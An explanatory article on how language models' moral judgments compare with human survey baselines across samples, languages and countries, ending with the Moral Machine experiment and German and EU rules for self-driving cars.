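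Marraffini and colleagues ran every version ten times, which gave 300 answers per model on impartial beneficence and 240 on instrumental harm. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. GPT-3.5 then converted each reply into a number from 1 to 7, or 0 if the model had refused. The researchers do not state whether they left the zeros out of the averages. If they included the zeros, a model that declined to discuss torture would look like one that strongly condemned it.

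The benchmark's "lay population" is the second OUS sample, the 282 people who averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm. They answered online in English, 63% were women, and about 80% had been to college. The word "lay" distinguishes them from moral philosophers, whose scores the benchmark also reports, grouped by the theory they hold. It doesn't mean they represent any country's public.

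### Which model is closer to people?

GPT-4 scored 3.64 on impartial beneficence, almost exactly the lay average, while Llama-3-70B scored 4.01, so GPT-4 looks more human. The table compares both scores with the available averages from other samples.

| Human sample | Average | Gap to GPT-4 | Gap to Llama-3-70B | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language, online | 3.65 | 0.01 | 0.36 | GPT-4 |
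| Latin America (mostly Argentina) | 3.88 | 0.24 | 0.13 | Llama-3-70B |
| Germany, before the pandemic | 4.33 | 0.69 | 0.32 | Llama-3-70B |
| Germany, after the main pandemic years | 4.09 | 0.45 | 0.08 | Llama-3-70B |

GPT-4 is closer to any human average below about 3.83, the point halfway between the two models, and Llama-3-70B is closer to any average above it.

The halfway point depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The scores above come from runs at a temperature of 0.5. At temperature 0, GPT-4 scored 3.77 and Llama-3-70B scored 4.06, which moves the halfway point to about 3.92. GPT-4 is then slightly closer to the Latin American average too, although Llama-3-70B remains closer to both German averages.

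GPT-4 scored 2.04 on instrumental harm, lower than every available sample average. Its score was 1.27 points below the English-language average, 1.34 below the Latin American average and at least 1.15 below the German averages.

The reversal doesn't show that Llama-3-70B had a more Latin American morality. The 0.23-point gap between the English-language and Latin American averages may come from the questionnaire rather than from people's attitudes, because no translation has passed the test needed to compare its averages with the English ones. The available data can't show which of these two models was closer to people in general.

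### Which conclusions survive a change of baseline?

The other models can be checked the same way. Marraffini and colleagues reported usable scores for 14 models on impartial beneficence and 11 on instrumental harm.

| Human sample | Models above its average on impartial beneficence | Models below its average on instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| English-language, online | 11 of 14 | 10 of 11 |
| Latin America | 11 of 14 | 10 of 11 |
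| Germany, before the pandemic | 9 of 14 | 9 of 11 |
| Germany, after the main pandemic years | 10 of 14 | 10 of 11 |

The models' rejection of instrumental harm is the more robust finding. Seven of the 11 scored 2.42 or less, at least three quarters of a point below the lowest human average. The team discarded four other scores on this dimension because the answers varied by more than a cut-off chosen by eye. Three of those four were also below all the human averages, so the exclusions didn't create the pattern.

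Not all models favour impartial beneficence more than people do, whichever human sample is used. Among the larger models, GPT-4 did not exceed the lay average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) and Claude 3 Opus (3.13) were clearly below it. Llama-3-70B was above it, but not significantly. The smallest models scored highest, from 5.37 to 6.14.

Marraffini and colleagues concluded that larger models resemble the lay sample more closely on this dimension. Against the earlier German average of 4.33, this is no longer clearly true. Claude 3 Opus is 1.20 points too low, while the much smaller Yi-6B is 1.04 points too high. The closest models are Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral, both of middling size. (The developers of several models haven't published their sizes, so any claim about size is approximate.)

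A Chinese baseline might change the results in the opposite direction. Figures from Oshiro and colleagues suggest that people score about a point lower on impartial beneficence in Chinese than in English, though the questionnaire may cause much of that gap. If testers used an average that low, even Claude 3 Opus would count as more impartial than people.

### What the statistical tests count

The benchmark's tests can make small gaps look more certain than they are. Putting one statement to a model ten times shows how stable its answer is, but doesn't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about its attitude. All 300 answers on impartial beneficence concern the same five statements. A tester who counted every answer separately could make almost any gap statistically significant by repeating the questions more.

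It is unclear how many values the tests used. With 300 independent answers, Llama-3-70B's gap of 0.36 points would be highly significant (a t value of about 3.6), but the published table marks it as non-significant. The team may have first averaged each statement over the six prompts, which would leave 50 values, still from only five statements.

The tests also appear to treat the human average as exact, since the published effect sizes are the gap divided by the spread of the model's own answers. But the human average comes from 282 people, with a standard deviation of 1.20, so it has a margin of error of about 0.14 points either way. The table marks GPT-4's gap of 0.12 points at temperature 0 as significant, although it is smaller than this margin.

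The standard deviations for people and models in the table measure different things. For people, the figure measures how much individuals' average scores differ from one another. For a model, it measures how much single answers vary across statements and prompts. A model that always answered the five statements with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the human figure. If every person gave those same five answers, the human figure would be zero, because everyone would have the same average. So a model with a spread like that of the lay sample does not necessarily reproduce the range of human opinion.

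### Newer models and other wordings

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly showed the same pattern of high scores for impartial beneficence and low scores for instrumental harm. They also showed how much the scores depend on the way researchers ask the questions.

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They used an extension of the benchmark with 90 further statements, which GPT-4 had drafted and three experts in utilitarianism had reviewed. They also wrote a reversed version of every statement. For example, one original statement is that it is morally correct to cause people extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions, and the reversed version is that it is morally correct to let the millions suffer instead. The team reversed the answer scale as well, so a consistent model should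 get the same score on both versions.

Most models' scores on instrumental harm shifted a great deal when the statements were reversed, in some cases past the neutral point. Llama 3.1 was the exception, with a stable score on harm but a large shift on impartial beneficence. Erisken and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output makes models react to whichever harm a statement mentions first. Another explanation is that a model may reject both the original statement and its reversal because it treats neither option as "morally correct". That would be coherent, but it would produce a low score on the original and a high one on the reversal. Under either explanation, the finding that models reject instrumental harm depends more on how the statements are worded than on which human sample the models are compared with.

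The 90 statements also lack a human baseline. Marraffini and colleagues had not given them to people, and Erisken and colleagues compared their results with human answers to the original nine. The justification is that models score similarly on both sets, but the similarity test allowed differences of up to a full point, more than four times the gap between the English-language and Latin American averages. Llama-3-70B's score on impartial beneficence rose from 4.01 to 4.48 on the longer set, which is enough to change which human sample it most resembles.

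A model's scores can also depend on whether it answers alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports OUS tests of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and three other models, first alone and then after discussion with copies of themselves. Discussion significantly changed instrumental harm scores in five of the six models and impartial beneficence scores in three. It is unclear whether impartial beneficence rose or fell, because the paper's text describes an overall rise while its table shows falls. The human averages come from people who answered individually, so they are a doubtful baseline for a group of models.

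*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these tests. In April 2026 the team gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, the OUS and six other questionnaires in English and Chinese. Most scored high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm. But the team compared models with people only on personality traits, and judged OUS scores against the scale's midpoint of 4. The lay sample averaged below 4 on both dimensions. A model that scores above 4 on impartial beneficence therefore exceeds the lay average, but one that scores "low" on instrumental harm could still accept it more than ordinary people do.

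The models also received different instructions from the human participants. They had to answer as an AI, from their usual tendencies, and could reply "N/A" if a statement had no equivalent for a machine. That is a reasonable reply to a question about giving up one's own leg. After an N/A or a refusal, the team repeated the question up to four times and kept the first valid answer, so some scores may include opinions that a model had at first declined to give.

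*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses only six of the nine OUS statements, three from each dimension. The published human averages don't apply to this subset, because people agree with some statements much more than others.

### The case for a single baseline

The best argument for the original sample is that its members read the same English statements as the models. Replacing them with Argentines or Germans would make the comparison more international, but would also require a translation, which may work differently from the original. It therefore makes sense to start with an English-speaking sample when the test is in English.

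The Latin American sample also gives some support for using a single baseline. Its averages are close to the English-language ones, while the models' scores on impartial beneficence range over three points. A tester who only wants to know whether a model is far from the human average would reach the same verdict with either sample. For example, Gemma's score of 6.14 is more than two points above both averages.

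Cost also matters. Most teams that test models can't afford representative surveys in many countries, so many reuse existing human data. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 scenarios that earlier researchers had put to people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with a single set of human values on choices about self-driving cars, even though countries differ on those choices. But teams that reuse data don't have to choose the smallest sample. For an English-language test, the representative sample of 1,300 Americans surveyed by Navajas and colleagues would be a better baseline than the sample of 282.

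A fixed baseline also makes it easier to follow models over time. If testers changed the human sample with every release, they couldn't tell whether the models or the people had changed. But comparing two versions of a model doesn't require a human sample, because the baseline cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The wording of the prompts does need to stay the same. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas had become more utilitarian from one version to the next. Himmelreich repeated that work with more wordings and argues that researchers should generally use several prompts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choices.

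A fixed human average also goes out of date, as the fall between the two German samples suggests. A model that matched people when researchers collected the data may not match them now.

None of these arguments makes the average a standard of good judgment. Kahane and colleagues designed the OUS to measure how far ordinary people lean towards utilitarianism, and they stress that people can reject the theory from very different moral outlooks, which the scale does not distinguish. A model could match the lay average of 3.65 and still answer differently from most people on kidneys, money and family, if the differences cancelled out. Marraffini and colleagues say they don't assume a correct answer to the dilemmas. But they also call the models' departures from human averages "intrinsic moral biases" to be addressed, which comes close to treating the baseline as a target.

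### Better ways to compare models with people

The simplest improvement is to use several baselines and report the range. On the four samples above, human averages run from 3.65 to 4.33 on impartial beneficence and from 3.19 to 3.38 on instrumental harm. Llama-3-70B is within the first range, GPT-4 is at its lower edge, and both are far below the second. This describes the two models without declaring either one more human. The ranges depend on which groups researchers have sampled, and these four include nobody from Asia or Africa. Differences in translation may also have widened the ranges.

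Testers can avoid part of that problem by matching the human sample to the language of the test. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) does this with a different moral questionnaire, using 1,282 Norwegians from a web panel as the human reference. For the OUS, the samples from Carron and colleagues' French version and Ambrasė and colleagues' German version could serve as baselines for models tested in those languages, although neither is nationally representative.

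An average also hides disagreement within a population. GPT-4 scored about one human standard deviation below the lay average on instrumental harm. If people's scores follow a bell curve, roughly 15% of the lay sample scored even lower, so GPT-4's view was unusual but within the range of human views. On the same assumption, Gemma scored higher on impartial beneficence than about 98% of people. These percentages are more informative than saying that both models differ significantly from humans.

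Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared whole distributions of verdicts from people and models. They collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with 51,776 judgments by its users, and asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. If 60% of people find an act acceptable and a model calls it acceptable every time, the gap between them is 40 percentage points. The average gap was 25 points for the best models. Gaps were small where people agreed, but rose to about 34 points for the GPT models where people were almost evenly split.

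Part of that rise is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. The result therefore shows that models are more uniform than people, not that they judge hard cases badly. The users of one English-language forum are also a single baseline, however fully researchers describe the spread of their opinions.

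Agreement among people can also serve as a baseline. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models matched the majority of human annotators on about 88% to 89% of ethical judgments, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. A tester needs both figures to see that the models departed from the majority about as often as people disagreed with each other. The leading models agreed with each other 91% of the time. For some purposes, researchers only need to compare models with each other, so the choice of human sample doesn't matter. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), for example, uses the benchmark's 90 statements to measure how similar two models are.

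Translation problems affect comparisons least when testers use the order of answers within each country. All 42 countries in the Moral Machine survey ranked the trolley cases in the same order, so a model that preferred pushing the stranger to diverting the trolley would differ from the majority pattern in every country, whatever the national percentages. Testers could also check whether a model ranks the nine OUS statements as people in each country do. But the order doesn't show how often a model accepts the sacrifice. A model that accepted it 10% of the time in Switch and 1% in Footbridge would pass the same test as one that accepted it 99% and 60% of the time, so testers would still need the range of human rates to tell them apart.

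## Do AI models change their answers with the language or country?

Language models often give different moral answers to the same question in different languages. But there is little evidence that these differences follow the views of the people who speak each language. Some may come instead from the translation, the wording of the prompt or how much a model reasons before it answers.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

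The widest test is MultiTP, which Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) adapted from the Moral Machine survey in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. The survey asked website visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. For MultiTP, the researchers wrote 460 short English cases, each a choice between two groups, such as a boy and an elderly man, and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. They listed the two groups in both orders, for a total of 98,440 questions. Because many models refuse such questions, each prompt ended with the beginning of an answer ("it should save...") for the model to complete.

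The test measures how often each model, in each language, spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. Only the choice between more and fewer lives concerns the trade-off in a sacrificial dilemma, and the test doesn't distinguish using someone as a means from harming them as a side effect.

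Jin and colleagues compared these rates with those of people in 130 countries, using a single score:

Misalignment = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅² + d₆²)

Each d is the gap between the model's rate and the human rate on one dimension, as a fraction. The score runs from 0 to about 2.45, and a model that is 24.5 percentage points off on every dimension scores 0.6. Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. GPT-4o Mini did worst, mainly because its answers were close to all-or-nothing. The method exaggerates this fault because a human rate combines the answers of people who disagree. Even a model that always gives the majority's answer will not match that rate.

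These models are now old, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match human choices on the Moral Machine more closely, even after controlling for model family and reasoning ability.

Misalignment varied between languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, it was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The Chinese and Spanish scores correspond to typical gaps of about 16 and 28 points per dimension. The model did no worse in less widely spoken languages (0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in Icelandic), and for most models misalignment had no significant correlation with the number of speakers. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that models are less aligned in smaller languages. But the number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text a model has learned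 from in that language.

AI models' answers vary with the language. The standard deviation of a model's own rates across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7 among the models, apparently in percentage points. These rates are more relevant here than misalignment scores, which can't show whether a model adapts to its users. Because people in different countries differ, a model's misalignment score would vary even if it gave identical answers in every language.

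The variation between languages doesn't seem to follow human cultural differences closely. Grouping languages by Llama 3.1 70B's answers put English with Finnish and Chinese, and Hungarian with Kazakh and Uyghur. Yet people in Britain and the United States answer trolley surveys very differently from people in China. In a group that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, the model valued animals' lives more than it did in other groups, for no obvious cultural reason.

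Wording alone also changes many answers. The team tested two Llama models in 14 languages with five rewordings of each question, and any two rewordings in the same language produced the same choice 81% of the time. Random changes would mostly cancel out over 460 questions. But all the questions share one template, so an awkward translation of its opening sentence would affect every answer in that language.

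### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a user switches from English to Chinese, the question and the reasoning usually both change language, so an ordinary test can't show which change altered the verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by asking models to reason in Chinese about English stories and in English about Chinese ones.

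Researchers used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection of moral questions. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged the stories in all four combinations of languages.

An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a model condemns 40% of the narrators when everything is in English, 33% when only the reasoning is in Chinese, 38% when only the story is, and 30% when both are. Changing the reasoning language lowers the rate by 7 points for English stories and 8 for Chinese ones, an average of 7.5. Changing the story language lowers it by 2 or 3 points, an average of 2.5. The actual averages across the nine models were:

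| Stories | Effect of changing the reasoning language | Effect of changing the story language |
|---|---|---|
| From Reddit | 7.2 points | 3.5 points |
| From the Chinese collection | 6.9 points | 3.3 points |

The reasoning language therefore had about twice the effect. The ratio was similar when the team used Google's translations instead of the original ones, which language models had produced. It fell to 1.6 on the Chinese stories when the team kept only the models that reliably reasoned in the instructed language.

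These figures are shifts in the average, which can be small even when many verdicts change. On the Reddit stories, changing the story's language altered about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. On the Chinese stories, it altered clearly more for four of the nine models. The changes caused by the story's language must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out, while reasoning in Chinese more consistently made models lenient. Claude Sonnet 4's average moved by less than 3 points whichever language changed, yet up to 19% of its verdicts differed between conditions.

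This leniency probably doesn't reflect Chinese morality. Li and colleagues found that the models ranked moral considerations in much the same order in both languages, and that the language mainly changed how readily they condemned anyone. General leniency also doesn't match the survey by Ding and colleagues, in which Chinese adults were more lenient than Americans only towards parents.

The instructions may have caused part of the effect. To make a model reason in Chinese, the team told it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so it may have imitated a Chinese person as well as using the language. When the team asked for answers in Chinese that applied English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and lenient verdicts tended to follow shorter reasoning.

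### How reasoning changes trolley choices

The length of the reasoning could matter because models choose differently when they reason first. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 self-driving car cases in English, half of them with groups of unequal size. Models saved the larger group 79% of the time when they reasoned before choosing, and 64% of the time when they had to choose first and explain afterwards.

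This 15-point difference arose without any change of language. So if models reason less in some languages, a tester could mistake the effect of shorter reasoning for a cultural difference. Six models trained to reason at length saved the larger group in 87% to 100% of cases, compared with 58% to 95% for their closest ordinary counterparts.

Samway and colleagues also had another model sort the stated reasons into those about outcomes and those about duties. On a scale from −1 (only duties) to 1 (only outcomes), explanations given after the choice averaged 0.23 and reasoning before it averaged 0.05. By this measure, the reasoning before the choice was almost evenly balanced, although the paper describes it as favouring duties. Models appealed less to outcomes when they reasoned before choosing, even though they saved more people.

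Part of the explanation is that the classification counts appeals to the equal value of every life as appeals to duty. Models that often made this appeal also tended to save the larger group, perhaps because five lives of equal value outweigh one. A model's stated theory, like a person's, is therefore a poor guide to its choices.

### Do the answers match those of local people?

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) make the most direct comparison with national opinion in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model that OpenAI had deployed widely, to rate how justifiable acts such as bribery, divorce, euthanasia and political violence are on a scale from 1 to 10. They took the questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, using the languages and wording of the original survey in each country. Because people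 and the model read the same text, a faulty translation is a less likely explanation for any mismatch.

The model's answers varied by language but didn't preserve the differences between countries. They were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries, and they differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey answers did.

The model did not accurately reflect local morals. It understated differences between countries on some subjects and exaggerated them on others. It condemned bribery and tax cheating almost everywhere, more strongly than people do. On questions such as abortion and homosexuality, its answers clustered around Western levels. The paper also calls the model stricter than non-Western publics on these questions, which is hard to reconcile with Western-level answers, so the direction of that gap is uncertain. On political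 violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's answers do.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. An enlarged version of their study covers 13 openly available models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in six languages. One of its four sets of dilemmas, UniMoral, includes judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. The team compared the models with the majority view in each language, using an accuracy measure called weighted F1, on which 1 is a perfect match:

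| Language | Match with the majority view among its speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

If the models adopted the morality of whichever language they were using, their scores should be about equal across languages. The low scores in Arabic and Hindi suggest the models handle the task badly in those languages. On an evenly balanced set of yes-or-no questions, guessing would score about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time would score about 0.33. Another possible reason is that people agreed less with each other in some languages, which would make the majority view harder to predict.

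Farid and colleagues examined explanations by one of the Qwen models and found that utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were most common. They connect this with an emphasis on duty in South Asia. But the model's Hindi explanations were also shorter, and Hindi was the language in which the models matched people least, so limited training in Hindi could also explain the exception.

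Training on more text in a language might not be enough to make a model's decisions reflect its speakers' values. Farid and colleagues matched phrases in the output of OLMo 2 to documents in its training data, which is public. About 89% of the matches for Chinese answers and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in the same language as the answer, and the shares for Arabic, Hindi and Russian were higher. Yet in their wider tests, models' decisions had little consistent relation to the values of the people who speak each language. The tracing can't explain why, because matching phrases don't establish which documents shaped a judgment.

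Tests with stories also find that models vary too little. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and models in 14 languages to write the moral of the same 14 stories. The lessons from GPT-4o and Gemini resembled people's, and human raters often preferred them. But the models' lessons differed less between languages than people's did, even though the prompts told the models to respond as native speakers from the relevant country. The human differences were also small. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two people's lessons scored 0.42 on average if they wrote in different languages and 0.43 if they wrote in the same one.

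Most of these studies are about harm or general values rather than helping strangers. Farid and colleagues cite one exception: Nair and others (2026) found that the language significantly changed how models classified the same acts of helping.

### Knowing a country's norms without applying them

A model can correctly predict how people in a country would answer a question and still give a different answer itself. Ramezani and Xu (2025) compared models' own ethical judgments with their predictions of local norms across 75 countries. According to Farid and colleagues, Ramezani and Xu found that the two differed and that the models' limitations were greater outside the West.

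A model's answer can conflict with local opinion for two reasons, which need different remedies. Suppose a model calls pushing the stranger permissible when someone asks in Chinese. If it also predicts that most people in China would approve, it is wrong about China, and an instruction to follow Chinese opinion wouldn't help. If it correctly predicts that most would object, it already has the information, and its answer depends on how the developers trained or instructed it. Testers therefore need to ask for both the model's own verdict and its prediction of local opinion. The verdict alone wouldn't distinguish these cases, and testers who saw only the prediction might wrongly assume that the model's advice follows local views.

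Researchers can compare a model's default answers with those it gives when told to answer as a person from a certain country. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) did this for a model called JEV, using American and Saudi personas. The default was closer to the American answers in 15 of 16 combinations of prompt style and language. In the exception, the prompt was in Arabic and asked about an unspecified third person, and the default answer fell midway between the two. This fits the distinction between predicting and judging, since a question about someone else invites a prediction, though it is only one case. The American and Saudi answers were also the model's imitations, not answers from real people.

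Developing a model in another country doesn't necessarily change its default values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) separately varied the language and the nationality in the prompt, and found that American values persisted in Chinese models.

### Disagreement among speakers of one language

A model that matched the majority view in every country would still misrepresent the people who disagree with the majority. Models already have this problem even in English. On the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a set of Reddit dilemmas collected by Russo and colleagues, they came close to people's verdicts only when people largely agreed.

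Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The team sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 82% of all mentions by models but 35% of those by people. Autonomy accounted for 22% of models' mentions and under 6% of people's.

Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender worked no better than using the best models without a persona. The team got much closer to human verdicts by recording which values people tend to mention on each topic, drawing a random selection of them for each answer, and telling the model to judge by those values. The average gap between human and model verdicts fell to 8 percentage points, from 22 for the best alternative, a panel of several models. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 points to 11.

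Random instructions make answers more varied whatever they contain, so variety alone might explain the improvement. But the same procedure did not improve the answers when the team replaced the 60 values with six broad moral categories. Specific information about what people say seems to have helped more than a demographic label. If the same is true of nationality, a model will need evidence from people in a country, not just the country's name, to represent their views.

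### How to tell the explanations apart

No single comparison can rule out every alternative to local morality, but each predicts a different result.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate a question into another language and back, then ask both English versions | The two English versions get different answers |
| Prompt wording | Ask several rewordings in each language | Rewordings change answers as much as languages do |
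| Thin training data | Add questions about the facts of each dilemma | The model also gets the facts wrong in that language |
| Imitation of a nationality | Vary the language and the named country separately | The country's name changes answers in every language |
| Local morals | Compare the answers with people in many countries | They fit local people better than people elsewhere |

The most important test compares a model's answers with those of people in many countries, and a low misalignment score isn't enough to pass it. In the Moral Machine's Switch dilemma, 82% of respondents in Germany and 58% in China accepted the sacrifice. A model that accepted it 70% of the time in both languages would be only 12 points off in each, without having adapted at all. A model that accepted it 80% of the time in German and 60% in Chinese would be 2 points off in each, and 22 points off if the tester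 swapped the two countries. This match could easily be luck with only two countries, so testers could use dozens and check whether a model's answers match the right countries better than randomly reassigned ones.

Two recent studies use parts of this design. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varies the language and the country label separately in ten personal dilemmas across ten countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asks GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It includes Arabic prompts about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and Spanish prompts about Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. The prompts in each group share a language, so translation can't explain any differences between countries in the same group.

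Testers also have to decide how closely a translated dilemma should follow the original. *Geometry of Values* (2026), which used Google Translate, treats its versions as a test of whether answers stay the same when the language changes, not of whether people in different cultures would understand the dilemma in the same way. *MET* (2026) criticises direct translation for leaving culture-specific details unadapted. But if testers adapt those details, a change in the answer may come from the new details rather than the language.

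Switch and Footbridge are the obvious sacrificial dilemmas to test models on, since human answers exist for 42 countries. A model that followed local views would accept both sacrifices less often in Chinese than in German. For some countries, though, the comparison with human answers wouldn't be fair. A model's answers in Vietnamese, for example, would be compared with those of people who had read the dilemmas in another language.

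## Should what people accept decide what a machine may do?

A survey can show what people would accept, but not whether that makes it right or gives anyone the authority to require it. Governments have already faced this question over self-driving cars. In the largest survey on the subject, people strongly preferred to spare the young over the old. A German ethics commission and later EU law barred the cars from acting on any such preference.

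### The Moral Machine experiment

The survey was the main part of the Moral Machine, the website that also ran the 42-country trolley survey. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, such as a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person or a cat. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In a manuscript of the paper, Awad and colleagues report over 2.3 million participants.

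Each session had 13 cases, two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives, and one that was entirely random. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the team estimate the effect of one feature while averaging out the others. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Since every case forced a choice between two groups, they must have saved the younger group about three times out of four.

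The other two strongest preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Almost half a million visitors answered questions about themselves, and none of these preferences reversed when the team split this group by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

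The team then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which Bago and colleagues later used in their trolley study. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some other countries with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also favoured women and fit people especially strongly, and had a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters weakly favoured pedestrians over passengers and moderately favoured people crossing legally. Translation probably doesn't explain the clusters, because the same ones appeared among visitors who looked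 only at the pictures and not the written descriptions.

### What regulators decided

In June 2017, more than a year before these results appeared, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gave the German transport minister 20 rules. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property, as most visitors to the Moral Machine did. Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" when an accident is unavoidable, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, which conflicts with the survey's results. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a car kills a child in such an accident, but they don't conclude that regulators should follow public opinion.

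The rules are less clear about whether the number of victims matters. Rule 9 forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving bases the prohibition on a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because this would treat them as mere instruments. The Commission treats programming in advance differently, because nobody yet knows who will be hurt. If a program lowers everyone's risk equally, each person has a reason to accept it beforehand, even those it later kills. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone in advance but harms a few.

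This argument depends heavily on people facing equal risks. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, one car a year must either hit five people or swerve and kill one. If everyone is equally likely to be in either group, a rule that cars must swerve cuts each person's yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. Now suppose the town has 100 cyclists, who always ride alone, and 900 pedestrians, who always walk in groups. The same rule cuts the pedestrians' risk from about 0.56% to zero and raises the cyclists' from zero to 1%. It still saves four lives a year, but the cyclists no longer have a self-interested reason to accept it.

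The Commission didn't conclude from the equal-risk argument that a car may kill one person to save several. It called such killing wrong without exception, though it could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. On numbers, then, it was more cautious than the German visitors to the Moral Machine, most of whom accepted the sacrifice in Switch. (They were judging a man at a lever, however, and might want a stricter rule for cars.)

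In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's article *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The government's later bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), requires that a car not weigh lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one or another.

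A binding EU regulation (EUR-Lex, 2022) prohibits "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" in the same situation. It also prohibits cars from ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the limit on how many self-parking cars manufacturers can register but left both provisions in place.

| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German rules, 2017 | EU regulation, 2022 |
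|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Strongly for humans | Humans first | Human life has the highest priority |
| More or fewer people | Strongly for more | No offsetting of victims, but reducing injuries overall may be justifiable | No explicit rule |
| Young or old | Strongly for the young | No distinction | No weighting |
| High or low status | For high status | No distinction | No weighting |
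| Passengers or pedestrians | Weakly for pedestrians | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | People outside must not rank below people inside |

After the German rules and before the EU regulation, an expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the team behind the Moral Machine, suggested a way to avoid ranking victims. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) treats a dilemma as the extreme case of distributing risk, which cars do constantly. A car that gives a cyclist more room leaves less for someone else. If cyclists suffer a larger share of deaths than their share of time on the road, regulators could require cars to give them more room, as long as the total harm to other road users doesn't rise. A car's behaviour in a dilemma would then be acceptable by default if the car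 had followed such principles up to that point and could not reasonably have avoided the situation.

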